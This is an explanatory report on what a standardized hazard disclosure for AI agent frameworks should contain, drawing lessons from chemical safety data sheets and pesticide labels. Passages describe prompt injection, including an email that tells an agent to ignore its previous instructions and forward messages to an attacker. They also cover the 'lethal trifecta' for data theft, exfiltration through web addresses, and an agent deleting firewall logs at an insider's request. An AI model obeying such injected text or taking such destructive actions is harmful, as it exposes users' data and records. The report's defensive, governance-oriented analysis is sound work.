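# What a standardized hazard disclosure for AI agent frameworks should contain

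## What an agent framework is and what a hazard disclosure is for

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending a message or changing a file. A language model on its own produces only text. An agent framework is the software around the model that turns this text into actions. It gives the model tools, memory and permissions, and runs it in a loop so that it can take one action after another. Engineers also call it a harness or a scaffold. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the open-source OpenClaw.

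A hazard disclosure is a document in which the maker of a dangerous product describes the harm the product can do. Chemicals come with safety data sheets, pesticides with labels, and prescription drugs with inserts. Agent frameworks have no standard equivalent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the features of 30 prominent agents and found no comparable scheme for documenting agents apart from itself and its predecessor. A hazard disclosure for an agent framework would be a standardized document that ships with the framework and covers what an agent running on it can do, what the software permits, and how it has failed in tests.

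### How the parts fit together

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm installs an agent on a work laptop. The agent reads the bookkeeper's mail, browses the web and runs commands on the laptop. Its standing task is to deal with new invoices.

The model takes in text and returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model. This agent has three tools: a mail connector, a browser and a command line. Memory holds information that should carry over from earlier sessions, for instance that the firm pays its suppliers on Fridays. Permissions limit what the agent may do with its tools. *AgentFlow* (2026), an analysis of agent programs, lists much the same parts and adds the prompt, the written instructions that give the agent its role and constraints.

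The loop ties these together. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) sets it out as an algorithm, which for the bookkeeper's agent runs roughly as follows:

1. The framework waits for an event, here the arrival of a mail.
2. It fetches the session so far and any relevant memories.
3. It assembles a system prompt from the agent's identity, the memories, the session and the descriptions of its tools and skills, and adds the event as the user's prompt.
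4. It sends the whole list of messages to the model and appends the model's reply to the list.
5. If the reply is a tool call, the framework runs the tool, appends the result to the same list and goes back to step 4, up to a maximum number of rounds.
6. When a stopping condition holds, it returns the finished messages.

The model might request the text of the mail, then the supplier's web page, then a command that saves the attached invoice in the accounts folder. The framework carries out or rejects each request, and the model has no direct access to the mailbox or the disk.

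In the published algorithm, the framework runs the tool as soon as it has parsed the request. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes a loop in which the framework applies its permission policies after parsing the request and before executing anything. Without that check, Liu notes, the agent can take destructive actions on the user's files and data, and without a cap on rounds it can run indefinitely.

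How finely those policies can divide up an action depends partly on the service the agent is using. Google's documentation for Gmail lists separate permissions that a program can request. One lets it view messages and settings, and another lets it send mail on the user's behalf. A broader permission lets it read, compose and send mail, but not delete mail immediately and permanently, bypassing the trash. The broadest also allows that kind of deletion, and Google tells developers to request it only if their program needs to delete mail that way. On the command line, by contrast, a single permission covers everything the bookkeeper's own account can do on the laptop, unless the framework restricts it.

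### Who controls each part

Several organisations have a hand in the bookkeeper's agent, and in the typical case none of them controls all of it.

| Part | In the bookkeeper's agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Proposes each step | The model developer trains it; the framework maker or deployer picks it |
| Loop | Calls the model, runs tools, stops | The framework maker |
| Tools | Mail connector, browser, command line | The tool author, or the framework maker for built-in tools |
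| Memory | Notes and past sessions | The framework maker designs the store; daily use fills it |
| Permissions | Which mail grants, which commands, which need consent | The framework maker sets the options and defaults; the deployer chooses among them |
| Surroundings | A work laptop on the firm's network | The deployer |

The deployer is the person or organisation that installs and configures the agent, in this case the bookkeeper's firm. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly distinguishes model developers, system providers, tool providers, deploying organisations and end users. IMDA revised the guidance in May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version separates the duties of platform providers from those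 of system providers and app developers. It also counts access controls, human approvals and logging among the core components of an agent.

The division varies by product. Staufer and colleagues note that OpenAI controls both the model and the framework of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. By contrast, they describe an agent made with a business-agent builder such as HubSpot's Breeze as a joint product, in which the platform cannot foresee every use and the business customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

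Frameworks also differ in which protections they include. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) tabulates these differences for several frameworks. OpenAI's Agents SDK includes tracing and checks on inputs and outputs, but leaves the deployer to add enforcement for individual actions. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK has a built-in permission model, but leaves the deployer to add a record of data lineage. A firm that switched from one to the other could easily assume that it still had the same protections.

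### Why a document about the model is not enough

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm sets up the same model as two agents. The first has Gmail's read-only grant and no command line. The second has the full mail grant and may delete files. Someone asks each agent to "clear out the old invoices", meaning the ones already in the archive, and the model misreads the request in the same way both times. The mail service blocks the first agent's attempt, but the second agent destroys years of records. Any document about the model would be identical in both cases, even though the two agents are different products for the firm.

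*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by six national cyber security agencies from five countries, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A model better at spotting suspicious requests might have refused, but narrower write access would have prevented the deletion with any model.

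Some researchers argue that the framework affects how safely a model behaves, as well as what it can access. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats safety as a property of a model operating through a particular framework in a particular environment. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and framework on 128 sandboxed workflows and found that the safety ranking of the models could change substantially between frameworks. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, the choice of framework mattered more for strong models than for weak ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation on 750 embodied tasks in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model.

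By contrast, *ShellBench* (2026) found that safety failure rates varied much more with the model than with the framework. In 53,100 runs on everyday tasks, across 55 configurations of eleven models, the choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in how often runs failed a safety criterion, and the choice of framework for 4.7%. The frameworks with the highest and lowest failure rates, Claude Code and Codex, were only 3.0 percentage points apart. The models ranged from 9.4% of runs for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

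These results are hard to reconcile fully because the studies use different tasks, models and frameworks. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that safety can change when a framework is added to a model, but that nobody yet knows which parts of the framework cause the change. A deployer who wants to know how often an agent will misbehave should probably examine the model first, so a hazard sheet has to name the models used in its tests. But a failure rate does not measure how much damage each failure can do, which depends partly on the agent's permissions. Those permissions are the strongest reason for a separate document about the framework, and they would justify one even if frameworks had no effect on behaviour.

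The firm also cannot rely on noticing trouble in daily use, because an agent can act unsafely and still produce correct work. In *ShellBench*, 2,589 of the 8,340 runs that failed a safety criterion (31%) passed every test of correctness.

### Hazard, risk and four other terms

OSHA's *Job Hazard Analysis*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, defines a hazard as "the potential for harm". With full mail permission, the bookkeeper's agent could permanently delete the mailbox, which is a hazard even if the agent never does it.

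Risk also depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be in a given use. IMDA lists access to sensitive data, the ability to write as well as read, and actions that are hard to reverse among the factors that raise severity. Autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to outside systems raise the likelihood. Recovering a deleted mailbox takes an afternoon if the firm backs up its mail every night, but the loss may be permanent if it has no backup. The framework maker can't know whether the firm has one, so it can state the hazard, but only the deployer can finish estimating the risk.

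A permission is what the software allows the agent to do, whether or not the agent ever does it. The bookkeeper's agent needs to read one mailbox, so permission to write to every inbox in the firm would be too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a nearly identical example of a permission that organisations grant by mistake.

An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. The firm might require one before the agent sends mail to an outside address. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes settings that let the user always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. IMDA recommends gates for irreversible actions such as permanent deletion and payments.

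A failure mode is a specific, testable way in which the agent does harm or departs from its instructions, such as "deletes files outside the folder it was told to tidy." A description like "sometimes unreliable" is too vague to test.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic's example is an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker. This can work because the framework appends the stranger's email to the same list of messages that holds the bookkeeper's instructions, and the model has to tell the two apart.

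In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. The bookkeeper's agent meets all three. Removing its permission to send mail would not be enough, because a browser can send data out inside a web address. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found attacks of that type on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. A sheet that described each tool separately would miss this hazard because it comes from the combination of tools.

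### Who would read a hazard sheet

The deployer has the most to decide: whether to install the framework, which permissions to grant, where to put approval gates, and which missing protections to build or buy. The default settings matter more than almost anything else for these decisions, because many deployers will never change them.

A security reviewer needs exact versions and test conditions to decide whether a proposed configuration meets the organisation's rules and which of the maker's tests to repeat. The end user makes smaller decisions many times a day, such as whether to approve the command on the screen. IMDA's baseline disclosure for end users covers the agent's range of actions, its access to data and the user's own responsibilities. In a small firm, the bookkeeper may fill all three roles.

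An insurer has to decide whether to cover the firm and at what price, so it needs sheets that are comparable across products. A regulator has to decide whether the maker told the truth and whether to step in. The last reader is other software, such as a company's gateway that might block any framework version with a known flaw, or a second agent that might check the first one's permissions before handing it a task. Such software works best with fixed fields and codes. The half page that suits the bookkeeper would be useless to it and to the security reviewer.

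### From knowledge to action

A disclosure prevents harm through its readers only if several things all happen. Suppose the framework's command line can delete files without confirmation. Somebody has to know this, and the maker has to state it truthfully. The bookkeeper has to find the statement, ideally before installing anything, and understand it. "Supports unrestricted shell execution" is accurate but will mean nothing to most bookkeepers. Finally, the bookkeeper has to act by changing the setting, adding a gate or choosing another product.

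The success rates of the five steps multiply, so if each step succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it (an invented figure), the whole chain succeeds in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of cases. Making one step perfect raises that only to 41%.

There are signs of weakness both in the safety information developers provide about agents and in the attention users pay to warnings. Anthropic writes that companies test their agents' resistance to prompt injection by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results. Most developers in the index publish little about safety. Anthropic also observes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts, which is also a problem with printed warnings.

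A disclosure can reduce hazards even if nobody reads it. A maker who has to write "deletes files without asking" on a public sheet may prefer to change that default before publishing.

Safety data sheets, pesticide labels, drug inserts and the documents that AI developers publish today handle these links very differently. Four questions make them comparable:

- Content: what must the document tell the reader, and in what form?
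- Checking: who, if anyone, compares it with the product, and does that happen before or after the sale?
- Penalty: what happens to the maker if it is false or incomplete?
- Effect: does it change what people do, including what the maker builds?

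## Safety data sheets: sixteen standard sections written by the manufacturer

A safety data sheet is a document in which the maker of a hazardous chemical describes its dangers and how to handle it safely. In the United States, the Hazard Communication Standard, which OSHA issued in November 1983, requires makers to write one. By 2004, when OSHA reviewed the standard's first twenty years in *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace*, the standard covered some 650,000 products in more than three million workplaces.

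The manufacturer classifies the chemical, writes the sheet and passes it to customers. Unlike pesticide labels, the sheets don't need an authority's approval before sale. They therefore provide forty years of experience with self-declared disclosure.

### How a chemical gets its warnings

The manufacturer first gathers the available scientific evidence and compares it with fixed criteria. In 2004, for example, a liquid counted as flammable if its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can catch fire, was below 100°F. One product can meet several criteria. Squelch and Sumner, in *ECHA Enforcement Forum Reports*, show a sample product with six classifications, including category 3 for flammable liquids and category 1B for cancer. Each classification has a code, such as H226 for the flammable liquid, that software can read as easily as a person can.

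Mixtures are harder to assess because makers test them less often than single chemicals. As a precaution, the standard requires makers in most situations to assume that a mixture has the same effects as its hazardous ingredients.

The criteria now come from the Globally Harmonized System, which the United Nations adopted in December 2002. Before that, American makers chose their own wording, and workers saw different warnings for the same hazard. The UN system assigns each hazard class and category a pictogram, a signal word such as "Danger" and a hazard statement such as "Fatal if swallowed". The maker still judges the evidence but has little freedom in how to word the result. OSHA aligned its standard with the UN system in 2012.

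The criteria don't require anyone to produce evidence, however. *An evaluation of engineered nanomaterial safety data sheets* quotes the standard's clarification that "there is no requirement for testing chemicals". This can be dangerous. For example, Bethlehem Steel's sheet for the condensate in a gas line at an Indiana plant did not mention flammability, because people thought the liquid was normally nonflammable. The condensate caught fire during a repair and killed two workers. Investigators later measured a sample's flash point at 29°F, far below the limit.

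### The sixteen sections

OSHA originally accepted safety data sheets in any format, because companies that already wrote them did not want to redo them. A committee of the chemical industry's trade association later developed a sixteen-section format, which the UN system adopted with two headings swapped.

| Section | Heading | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identification | Product name, uses, supplier, emergency number |
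| 2 | Hazard identification | Classification and label warnings |
| 3 | Composition | Ingredients and concentrations |
| 4 | First-aid measures | Treatment for each route of exposure |
| 5 | Firefighting measures | What to put on a fire, and what not to |
| 6 | Accidental release measures | How to contain and clean up a spill |
| 7 | Handling and storage | Precautions in normal use |
| 8 | Exposure controls and personal protection | Exposure limits, ventilation, gloves, masks |
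| 9 | Physical and chemical properties | Flash point, boiling point, appearance |
| 10 | Stability and reactivity | Conditions and materials to avoid |
| 11 | Toxicological information | Evidence on health effects |
| 12 | Ecological information | Effects on the environment |
| 13 | Disposal considerations | How to discard the product |
| 14 | Transport information | Shipping classification |
| 15 | Regulatory information | Other laws that apply |
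| 16 | Other information | Date of the last revision |

Hodson and colleagues point out that only twelve of the sixteen sections are mandatory in the United States. Sections 12 to 15 cover matters other than exposure hazards.

The order puts the information workers and emergency crews need near the front, followed by the technical data. A firefighter who doesn't know a product can go straight to section 5. The fixed order also helps inspectors notice missing information.

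### Label, sheet and training

The sheet is one of three parts that OSHA designed to work together. The label on the container gives a brief warning, which OSHA kept short because it believed people are less likely to read a label with more text. The sheet is a reference document, mainly for safety and health professionals. A worker may only need to know that a chemical is acutely toxic, while a doctor may want to know the lethal dose.

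The employer provides the third part, training, which explains the other two and covers what the manufacturer can't know, such as how the workplace uses the chemical.

A correct sheet can fail to protect workers who lack training. At a Georgia-Pacific paper mill in Alabama, sodium hydrosulfide drained into a sewer that contained sulfuric acid, and the two formed hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed two contractors. The manufacturer had warned about this reaction in its sheet and advised keeping large spills out of sewers. Investigators found that the contractors did not have enough training to understand the hazard.

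### Updates and trade secrets

A maker who learns of significant new information about a chemical's hazards, or about ways to protect against them, has three months to add it to the sheet. Because this period begins only when the maker learns of the information, a maker can avoid the deadline by not looking for problems. Three months is also a long time for an agent framework, which may go through many releases in that period.

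European suppliers must send an updated sheet to everyone who bought the chemical in the previous twelve months. About 19% of the suppliers that inspectors visited in 2023 had no routine for doing this, according to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

The American standard also protects trade secrets. A manufacturer may withhold the exact identity or concentration of an ingredient, but it must note the omission on the sheet and still describe the ingredient's properties and effects. In a medical emergency, it must immediately tell the treating doctor what the ingredient is. A similar rule could let a framework maker keep the design of a safety filter private while requiring it to report what got past the filter.

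### The 2024 revision and its deadlines

OSHA revised the standard in May 2024, mainly to match the seventh revision of the UN system. It then ran late with its own guidance on how to comply. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) moved every deadline back by four months:

- 19 May 2026: makers, importers and distributors, for single substances
- 20 November 2026: employers, for single substances
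- 19 November 2027: makers, importers and distributors, for mixtures
- 19 May 2028: employers, for mixtures

Employers do not write the sheets. Their deadlines are for updating workplace labels, the written hazard programme and training on newly identified hazards (Bergeson, 2026, *Revised HCS November 20, 2026, Deadline for Employers Is Fast Approaching*). Until the relevant date, everyone may follow the 2012 version of the standard, the 2024 version or a combination.

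The first two deadlines have passed. Occupational Health & Safety's *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (2026) reports an analysis of more than four million current American sheets, which found that 50.7% had not changed since the new rule took effect. The figure comes from SDS Manager, a company that manages such sheets. It does not mean that half of all manufacturers are breaking the law, because they have another year to update sheets for mixtures. But it is a problem for employers, because a typical binder or shared folder doesn't show which sheets predate the new rule.

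### How accurate the sheets are

In 1991 OSHA commissioned a study of 150 sheets. An occupational physician and a toxicologist compared each one with standard reference works in four areas.

| Area | Sheets that were fully accurate |
|---|---|
| Health effects | 37% |
| First aid | 76% |
| Personal protective equipment | 47% |
| Exposure limits | 47% |
| All four | 11% |

If errors in the four areas had been independent, about 6% of the sheets would have been accurate in all four. The actual figure was 11%, which suggests that errors tended to fall on the same sheets, perhaps because some makers were more careful than others. OSHA points out that the evaluators rated only 10% of the sheets as inaccurate overall, and that sheets from 1988 to 1990 seemed better than older ones. It also argues, fairly, that nobody has done a comprehensive study, but this means that after twenty years OSHA didn't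 know how often its main disclosure document was wrong.

Safety data sheets can still be unreliable despite the standard format. In 2016 and 2017, after the 2012 reform, Hodson and colleagues collected one nanomaterial sheet from each of 86 manufacturers. They discarded 19 undated sheets and rated 24 of the remaining 67 (36%) as unreliable. The worst of these consisted largely of stock phrases such as "no data available".

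The same study also applied a stricter test with four questions specific to nanomaterials, such as whether the sheet gave the size of the particles. Only two of the 67 sheets were satisfactory, and 53 needed significant improvement. Sheets scored worse on this test if they lacked toxicity data, which the law does not require manufacturers to produce. Nanomaterials are a hard case because the science is young, but this also makes them a closer parallel to agent frameworks than long-established solvents are.

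An earlier dispute over toluene diisocyanate, a chemical that causes asthma, was also about the difference between complying with the standard and informing workers. Researchers found that only half of the sheets from 30 manufacturers mentioned asthma. Some of the others used phrases like "allergic respiratory sensitization", which the researchers thought might not make the risk clear. OSHA replied that such wording satisfies the standard. Both were probably right, but the word "asthma" would have been more useful to a worker with a tight chest.

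### Dimethylmercury and the Napp explosion

Two fatal accidents show how a sheet can go wrong even when its maker has filled it in.

A university researcher working with dimethylmercury wore latex gloves, as the sheet recommended. One or more drops fell on the back of a gloved hand. Ten months later the researcher died of the exposure. An independent laboratory then tested the gloves and found that dimethylmercury passes through latex almost instantly.

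No OSHA rule had required the maker to run that test. The glove advice was specific and easy to follow, and an inspector checking for blank fields would have had no objection. The advice would have been more useful if it had said whether anyone had tested the recommended glove against this chemical, and how long the glove held. Such details are still often missing. ChemRadar's *ECHA Holds Webinar on SDS Inspection Findings* lists glove types and breakthrough times (how long a chemical takes to get through the material) among the gaps that European inspectors found in section 8.

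The other accident happened at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey. Water got into a blender of water-reactive chemicals and started a self-sustaining decomposition reaction. During an emergency operation to unload the blender, the contents ignited, destroying the plant and killing five workers.

The sheets were the only information anyone used to plan the emergency response. The sheet for one ingredient advised fighting a fire with copious amounts of water, the sheet for another advised using no water at all, and the sheet for the finished product recommended a water spray. The first two instructions may each have been reasonable for a chemical stored alone, but the blender contained both chemicals.

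OSHA afterwards warned employers that sheets for raw materials may not identify all the hazards of mixing them. Agent tools raise a similar difficulty when a deployer combines them. The Napp case was worse than an omission, though, because the finished product had its own sheet, which also recommended water.

These cases don't show how often faulty sheets cause accidents. OSHA reviewed the reports that the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, had completed by the end of 2003. Several mentioned faulty sheets, but none named an inaccurate sheet as a root or contributing cause.

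### What workers understand

A second study that OSHA commissioned in 1991 tested 91 workers on four sheets each. The workers answered questions using the sheets and on average understood about two thirds of the information. They did best on direct instructions, such as what to do in a fire, and on how a substance can enter the body. They had more trouble with effects on particular organs and with telling a chemical's immediate effects from its long-term ones.

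Readers with more education did not do much better. In a separate test, printing employees with fifteen years of formal education scored 66%. At a large research laboratory, trained workers who spoke English as their first language still did not understand a third of the information.

Eighteen of the 91 workers also took a test on an International Chemical Safety Card. These cards summarise the essentials for the shop floor in standard phrases, and an international group of experts reviews them. The average score on the card was between 6% and 23% higher than on the four sheets. With so few people, the size of the gain is uncertain, and it could come from the card's brevity, standard wording or expert review. The result is still some reason to think a short, plain version would help.

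OSHA rejected a second sheet for workers, arguing that the label already provides a summary and that two sheets would double the paperwork. But TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, recommended that smaller firms receive shorter, more practical information in addition to the full sheet. OSHA's paperwork objection is weaker for software, because a maker could generate both from the same data.

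*Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets (2008)* reviewed 24 studies spanning more than fifteen years. Most of the studies of accuracy found sheets that omitted some of the chemicals present, including some known carcinogens. Complex language was associated with low comprehension. Studies of whether workers knew about and used the sheets also found poor results. Because the studies used very different methods, averaging their results would be meaningless, but their agreement is more persuasive.

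### What European inspectors found

European law requires similar sheets, and national inspectors have checked them in several joint projects under ECHA's Enforcement Forum.

| Results published | Sheets checked | Non-compliant | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7,049 | 17% | Language and the sixteen required headings |
| 2013 | 4,500 | 52% | Content of sections 1, 2, 3, 8 and 15 |
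| 2019 | 3,134 | 33% | Data in sections 2, 3, 9, 11, 12 and 16 |
| 2024 | Over 2,500 | 35% | New legal requirements, quality of content, and whether the supplier provided a sheet at all |

The first and third rows come from Squelch and Sumner, and the second from Suleiman (2019), in *Learning from enforcement on the supply chain and extended Safety Data Sheet*. The last row comes from an ECHA podcast about the project.

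The projects measured different things, so the last three rows do not necessarily show progress, though ECHA's staff partly read them that way. The 17% in the first row covers only language and format, and it leaves out 1,825 sheets that suppliers should have provided but had not. The 35% in the last row includes missing sheets. Adding the missing sheets to the first row would raise its figure from 17% to about 43%.

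The law changed between projects too, and inspectors did not draw random samples. ECHA's *Forum REF-6 Project Report* (2019) states that its results do not necessarily represent the whole market. Suleiman, who chaired the working group for the latest project, said in the podcast that the overall trend seems to be improving but that people should take this "with a pinch of salt".

In the latest project, suppliers failed to provide a required sheet in only about 4% of cases, but 27% of the sheets contained information that inspectors considered incorrect or implausible. The common faults had been seen before and included wrong classifications, incomplete ingredient lists and missing details on protective equipment.

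ECHA's *Report on Improvement of Quality of SDS* (2019) reviewed 197 sheets section by section and found that information on "uses advised against" was missing or inadequate in 66% of them. The report suggests that an ambiguous legal requirement may be the cause. This field would be one of the most valuable on a sheet for an agent framework, so its instructions would have to state when a maker may leave it empty.

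Inspectors can also find faults without testing a product, by comparing two documents about it. European companies must notify poison centres of what their hazardous mixtures contain. ECHA's *Enforcement of the notifications to the Poison Centres* (2026) covers 1,597 mixtures that inspectors checked in the first half of 2025. For 17% of mixtures, the notification did not match the safety data sheet, most often on ingredients and toxicity. At least one of the two documents must have been wrong or out of date.

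### What regulators punish

Carter and Kim, in *OSHA's Update on the Hazard Communication Standard*, give the American enforcement figures for fiscal year 2024. OSHA issued 3,107 citations under the standard after 1,737 inspections, with penalties of $4,838,954. That is about $1,560 per citation. The most frequent violations were, in order:

1. having no adequate written hazard programme
2. failing to train workers
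3. failing to keep sheets where workers can get at them
4. failing to obtain or develop sheets
5. failing to label containers in the workplace

Most of these are failures by the employer who uses the chemical, and an inspector can establish them by asking for a binder and talking to a few workers. Checking whether section 11 of a sheet is true is much harder, and OSHA acknowledged in 2004 that most of its citations did not concern accuracy.

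In 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that OSHA take action against manufacturers that consistently produced faulty sheets. OSHA replied that it could not show that any one manufacturer was a repeat offender, because there were too many chemicals and each sheet took too much work to check. In 2004 it announced a more modest plan to list the critical words that an accurate sheet must contain for each of a few chemicals, and to have inspectors look for them. If a sheet was deficient, OSHA would send the manufacturer a letter asking for a correction, and might issue a citation only if the manufacturer ignored the letter.

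European inspectors are similarly lenient. ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers* reports that inspectors took 665 enforcement measures in an earlier project on sheets with detailed conditions of use. Of these, 69% were verbal or written advice and 4% were fines.

The greater threat to manufacturers in the United States comes from the courts, where an injured person can sue them for failing to warn. OSHA notes that such suits can be very expensive and affect the length and complexity of the sheets. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits has good reason to add warnings and little reason to remove them. Liability may therefore make sheets both more complete and harder to read.

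### Whether the sheets change what people do

OSHA defends the standard by saying that it gave employers information they previously could not count on getting, and that employers acted on it. Some companies provided sheets voluntarily before 1983, but the quality varied and the companies claimed many trade secrets.

The best evidence for this is a GAO survey, reported in 1991 and 1992, that received 1,120 responses from employers. More than 56% of employers reported a "great" or "very great" improvement in the availability of hazard information and in management's awareness of hazards. Almost 30% had replaced a hazardous chemical with a less hazardous one because of information on a data sheet.

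These are employers' own accounts, without a comparison group, and they don't show whether injuries fell. The same survey found 52% of employers out of compliance with the standard, often because they knew little about it. Still, 30% is a large effect for a document with such a poor record on accuracy and comprehension. The study that found only 11% of sheets accurate in all four areas dates from about the same time as the survey.

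One explanation is that substitution skips most of the steps between knowing about a hazard and acting on it. A single buyer compares two products before purchase, and nobody on the shop floor has to read or remember anything. But the comparison depends heavily on both makers being honest. If one lists a hazard and the other leaves it out, the buyer may well choose the more dangerous product.

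## Pesticide labels: approved text that binds the user

In the United States, a company cannot sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved both the product and the wording of its label. Using a pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label is an offence. Safety data sheets have no equivalent of either rule. Pesticide labels are therefore a good test of whether prior approval and binding instructions would fix the weaknesses of self-declared disclosure.

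### From test data to an approved label

The governing law is the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). Under the original Act of 1947 the government could not refuse to register a pesticide, and the present system dates from 1972. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The maker submits the product's formula, its test data and what it knows about possible harm, together with a proposed label.
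2. The EPA reviews all of this. It must conclude that the pesticide will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects", and that the label contains every necessary warning and nothing false or misleading.
3. The EPA registers the product, and the maker must sell it with the approved label.
4. A maker who wants to change the label usually has to apply for an amended registration. It can make minor changes by notifying the EPA.
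5. The maker must report new information about harm. The EPA can demand more data, require new wording or cancel the registration, and it must review each registration every 15 years.

Under FIFRA, EPA decides whether a pesticide's risks are "unreasonable" by weighing them against its economic and social benefits. An approved pesticide can therefore still be very dangerous, and EPA rules forbid makers from calling one "safe" or "nontoxic to humans and pets" on the label.

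Step 1 removes one of the main faults of safety data sheets, which is that their makers can leave a hazard untested. But the tests are expensive. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a separate opinion in the same case that they keep out companies that can't afford scientific studies. The same rule would be hard on small groups of volunteers who maintain agent frameworks.

Step 4 would be a bigger problem for agent frameworks, which change far more often than a pesticide's formula does. An authority would have to review sheets constantly or hold up releases, including those that fix security flaws.

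### What the label must contain

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Pesticides and Devices* (2019) includes rules for a signal word, a warning to keep the product away from children, first-aid instructions, and precautionary statements about physical hazards and hazards to people. The label must also list the ingredients and give directions for use.

The signal word depends on how poisonous or irritating the product is. The thresholds below come from the Code of Federal Regulations. The LD50 is the dose per kilogram of body weight that kills half of the test animals, and the LC50 is the concentration in air that does the same.

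| | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal word | DANGER | WARNING | CAUTION | CAUTION or none |
| Swallowed (LD50, mg/kg) | Up to 50 | Over 50 to 500 | Over 500 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
| On the skin (LD50, mg/kg) | Up to 200 | Over 200 to 2,000 | Over 2,000 to 20,000 | Over 20,000 |
| Inhaled (LC50, mg/litre) | Up to 0.2 | Over 0.2 to 2 | Over 2 to 20 | Over 20 |
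| Eye irritation | Corrosive, or clouding that lasts over 7 days | Clouding that clears within 7 days, or irritation that lasts 7 days | Irritation that clears within 7 days | None |
| Skin irritation | Corrosive | Severe at 72 hours | Moderate at 72 hours | Mild or slight |

The worst of the five results determines the signal word. A product with an oral LD50 of 600 and a skin LD50 of 1,500 is in category III for swallowing and category II for skin contact, so its label must carry WARNING. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), if a product is in category I because it is poisonous, and not only because it is corrosive, its label must also carry the word "Poison" in red and a skull and crossbones.

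Other published tables use different thresholds. University of Maryland Extension's *EPA Signal Words According to Toxicity Categories* (2021) puts the limit for inhaled DANGER products at 0.05 mg per litre instead of 0.2. A product at 0.1 would be labelled DANGER under the 0.2 limit and WARNING under the 0.05 limit.

The signal words cover only immediate harm. A weedkiller that caused cancer after twenty years of use could carry CAUTION or no signal word at all. A reader could easily mistake a mild signal word for a rating of all the product's hazards. The two dissenting justices in *Durnell* noted that no EPA regulation specifies when a label needs a cancer warning.

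The EPA also classifies some pesticides as "restricted use," and only trained, certified applicators may apply them. Agent frameworks have no similar restriction, and anyone who can install one can give it full access to a mailbox.

### Inspectors and penalties

Even a homeowner spraying a backyard with a product from a local shop must follow the label, though Thomas thought that applying the duty this far probably exceeded Congress's powers. Violators face civil fines, and those who knowingly break the rules also face criminal prosecution. The states do much of the inspection and can add their own penalties, which in Arkansas run up to $25,000 per violation, according to the Arkansas Department of Agriculture.

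Inspections for misuse often begin with a complaint from someone whose plants have died. The Minnesota Department of Agriculture's *Dicamba Damage Complaints* explains that inspectors, who act only on written complaints, can visit the site, diagnose the damage from its symptoms, collect spraying records and take samples for a laboratory. In 2017 the department received 249 complaints about the weedkiller dicamba and conducted 56 official investigations.

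An investigation also may not help the person who complained. The Kansas Department of Agriculture (2017) warned farmers that its inspectors look for breaches of the law and do not assess the damaged area or the financial loss. Dicamba can travel for miles, but a vegetable grower in Illinois said in IPM Newsroom's *Pesticides can drift for miles, injuring plants. That can hurt farmers' bottom-line* (2026) that the state can hold only neighbouring landowners accountable.

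### Dicamba: ten years of longer labels

Dicamba kills broadleaf weeds but also kills or injures ordinary soybeans. Seed companies developed soybeans and cotton that tolerate it, so farmers can spray it "over the top" of these crops as they grow. If the chemical moves off the field, it can harm other people's plants.

The EPA allowed over-the-top spraying of dicamba from 2017, with a label that Scott (2022) called "very complex & detailed" in *2021 Drift Data Review & Dicamba Update*. Scott ran pesticide regulation in Indiana, where complaint figures cover the years before and after the change. The last column is Scott's total for all drift complaints minus the total for dicamba.

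| Year | What changed | Dicamba complaints in Indiana | Other drift complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Before over-the-top approval | 5 | 85 |
| 2017 | Over-the-top approval | 134 | 99 |
| 2018 | More federal restrictions | 158 | 73 |
| 2019 | Extra restrictions in some states | 197 | 147 |
| 2020 | Indiana bans use after 20 June; a court cancels the federal approval | 83 | 148 |
| 2021 | New federal approval with a 30 June cut-off; Indiana keeps 20 June | 66 | 129 |

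The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the registrations in June 2020, finding that the EPA had "substantially understated risks that it acknowledged and failed entirely to acknowledge other risks". The EPA had misjudged the hazard even though it had read the label before the sale, as the law requires. Its Inspector General later reported that senior managers had changed career scientists' analyses without documenting their reasons, and that political considerations had influenced the agency's decision.

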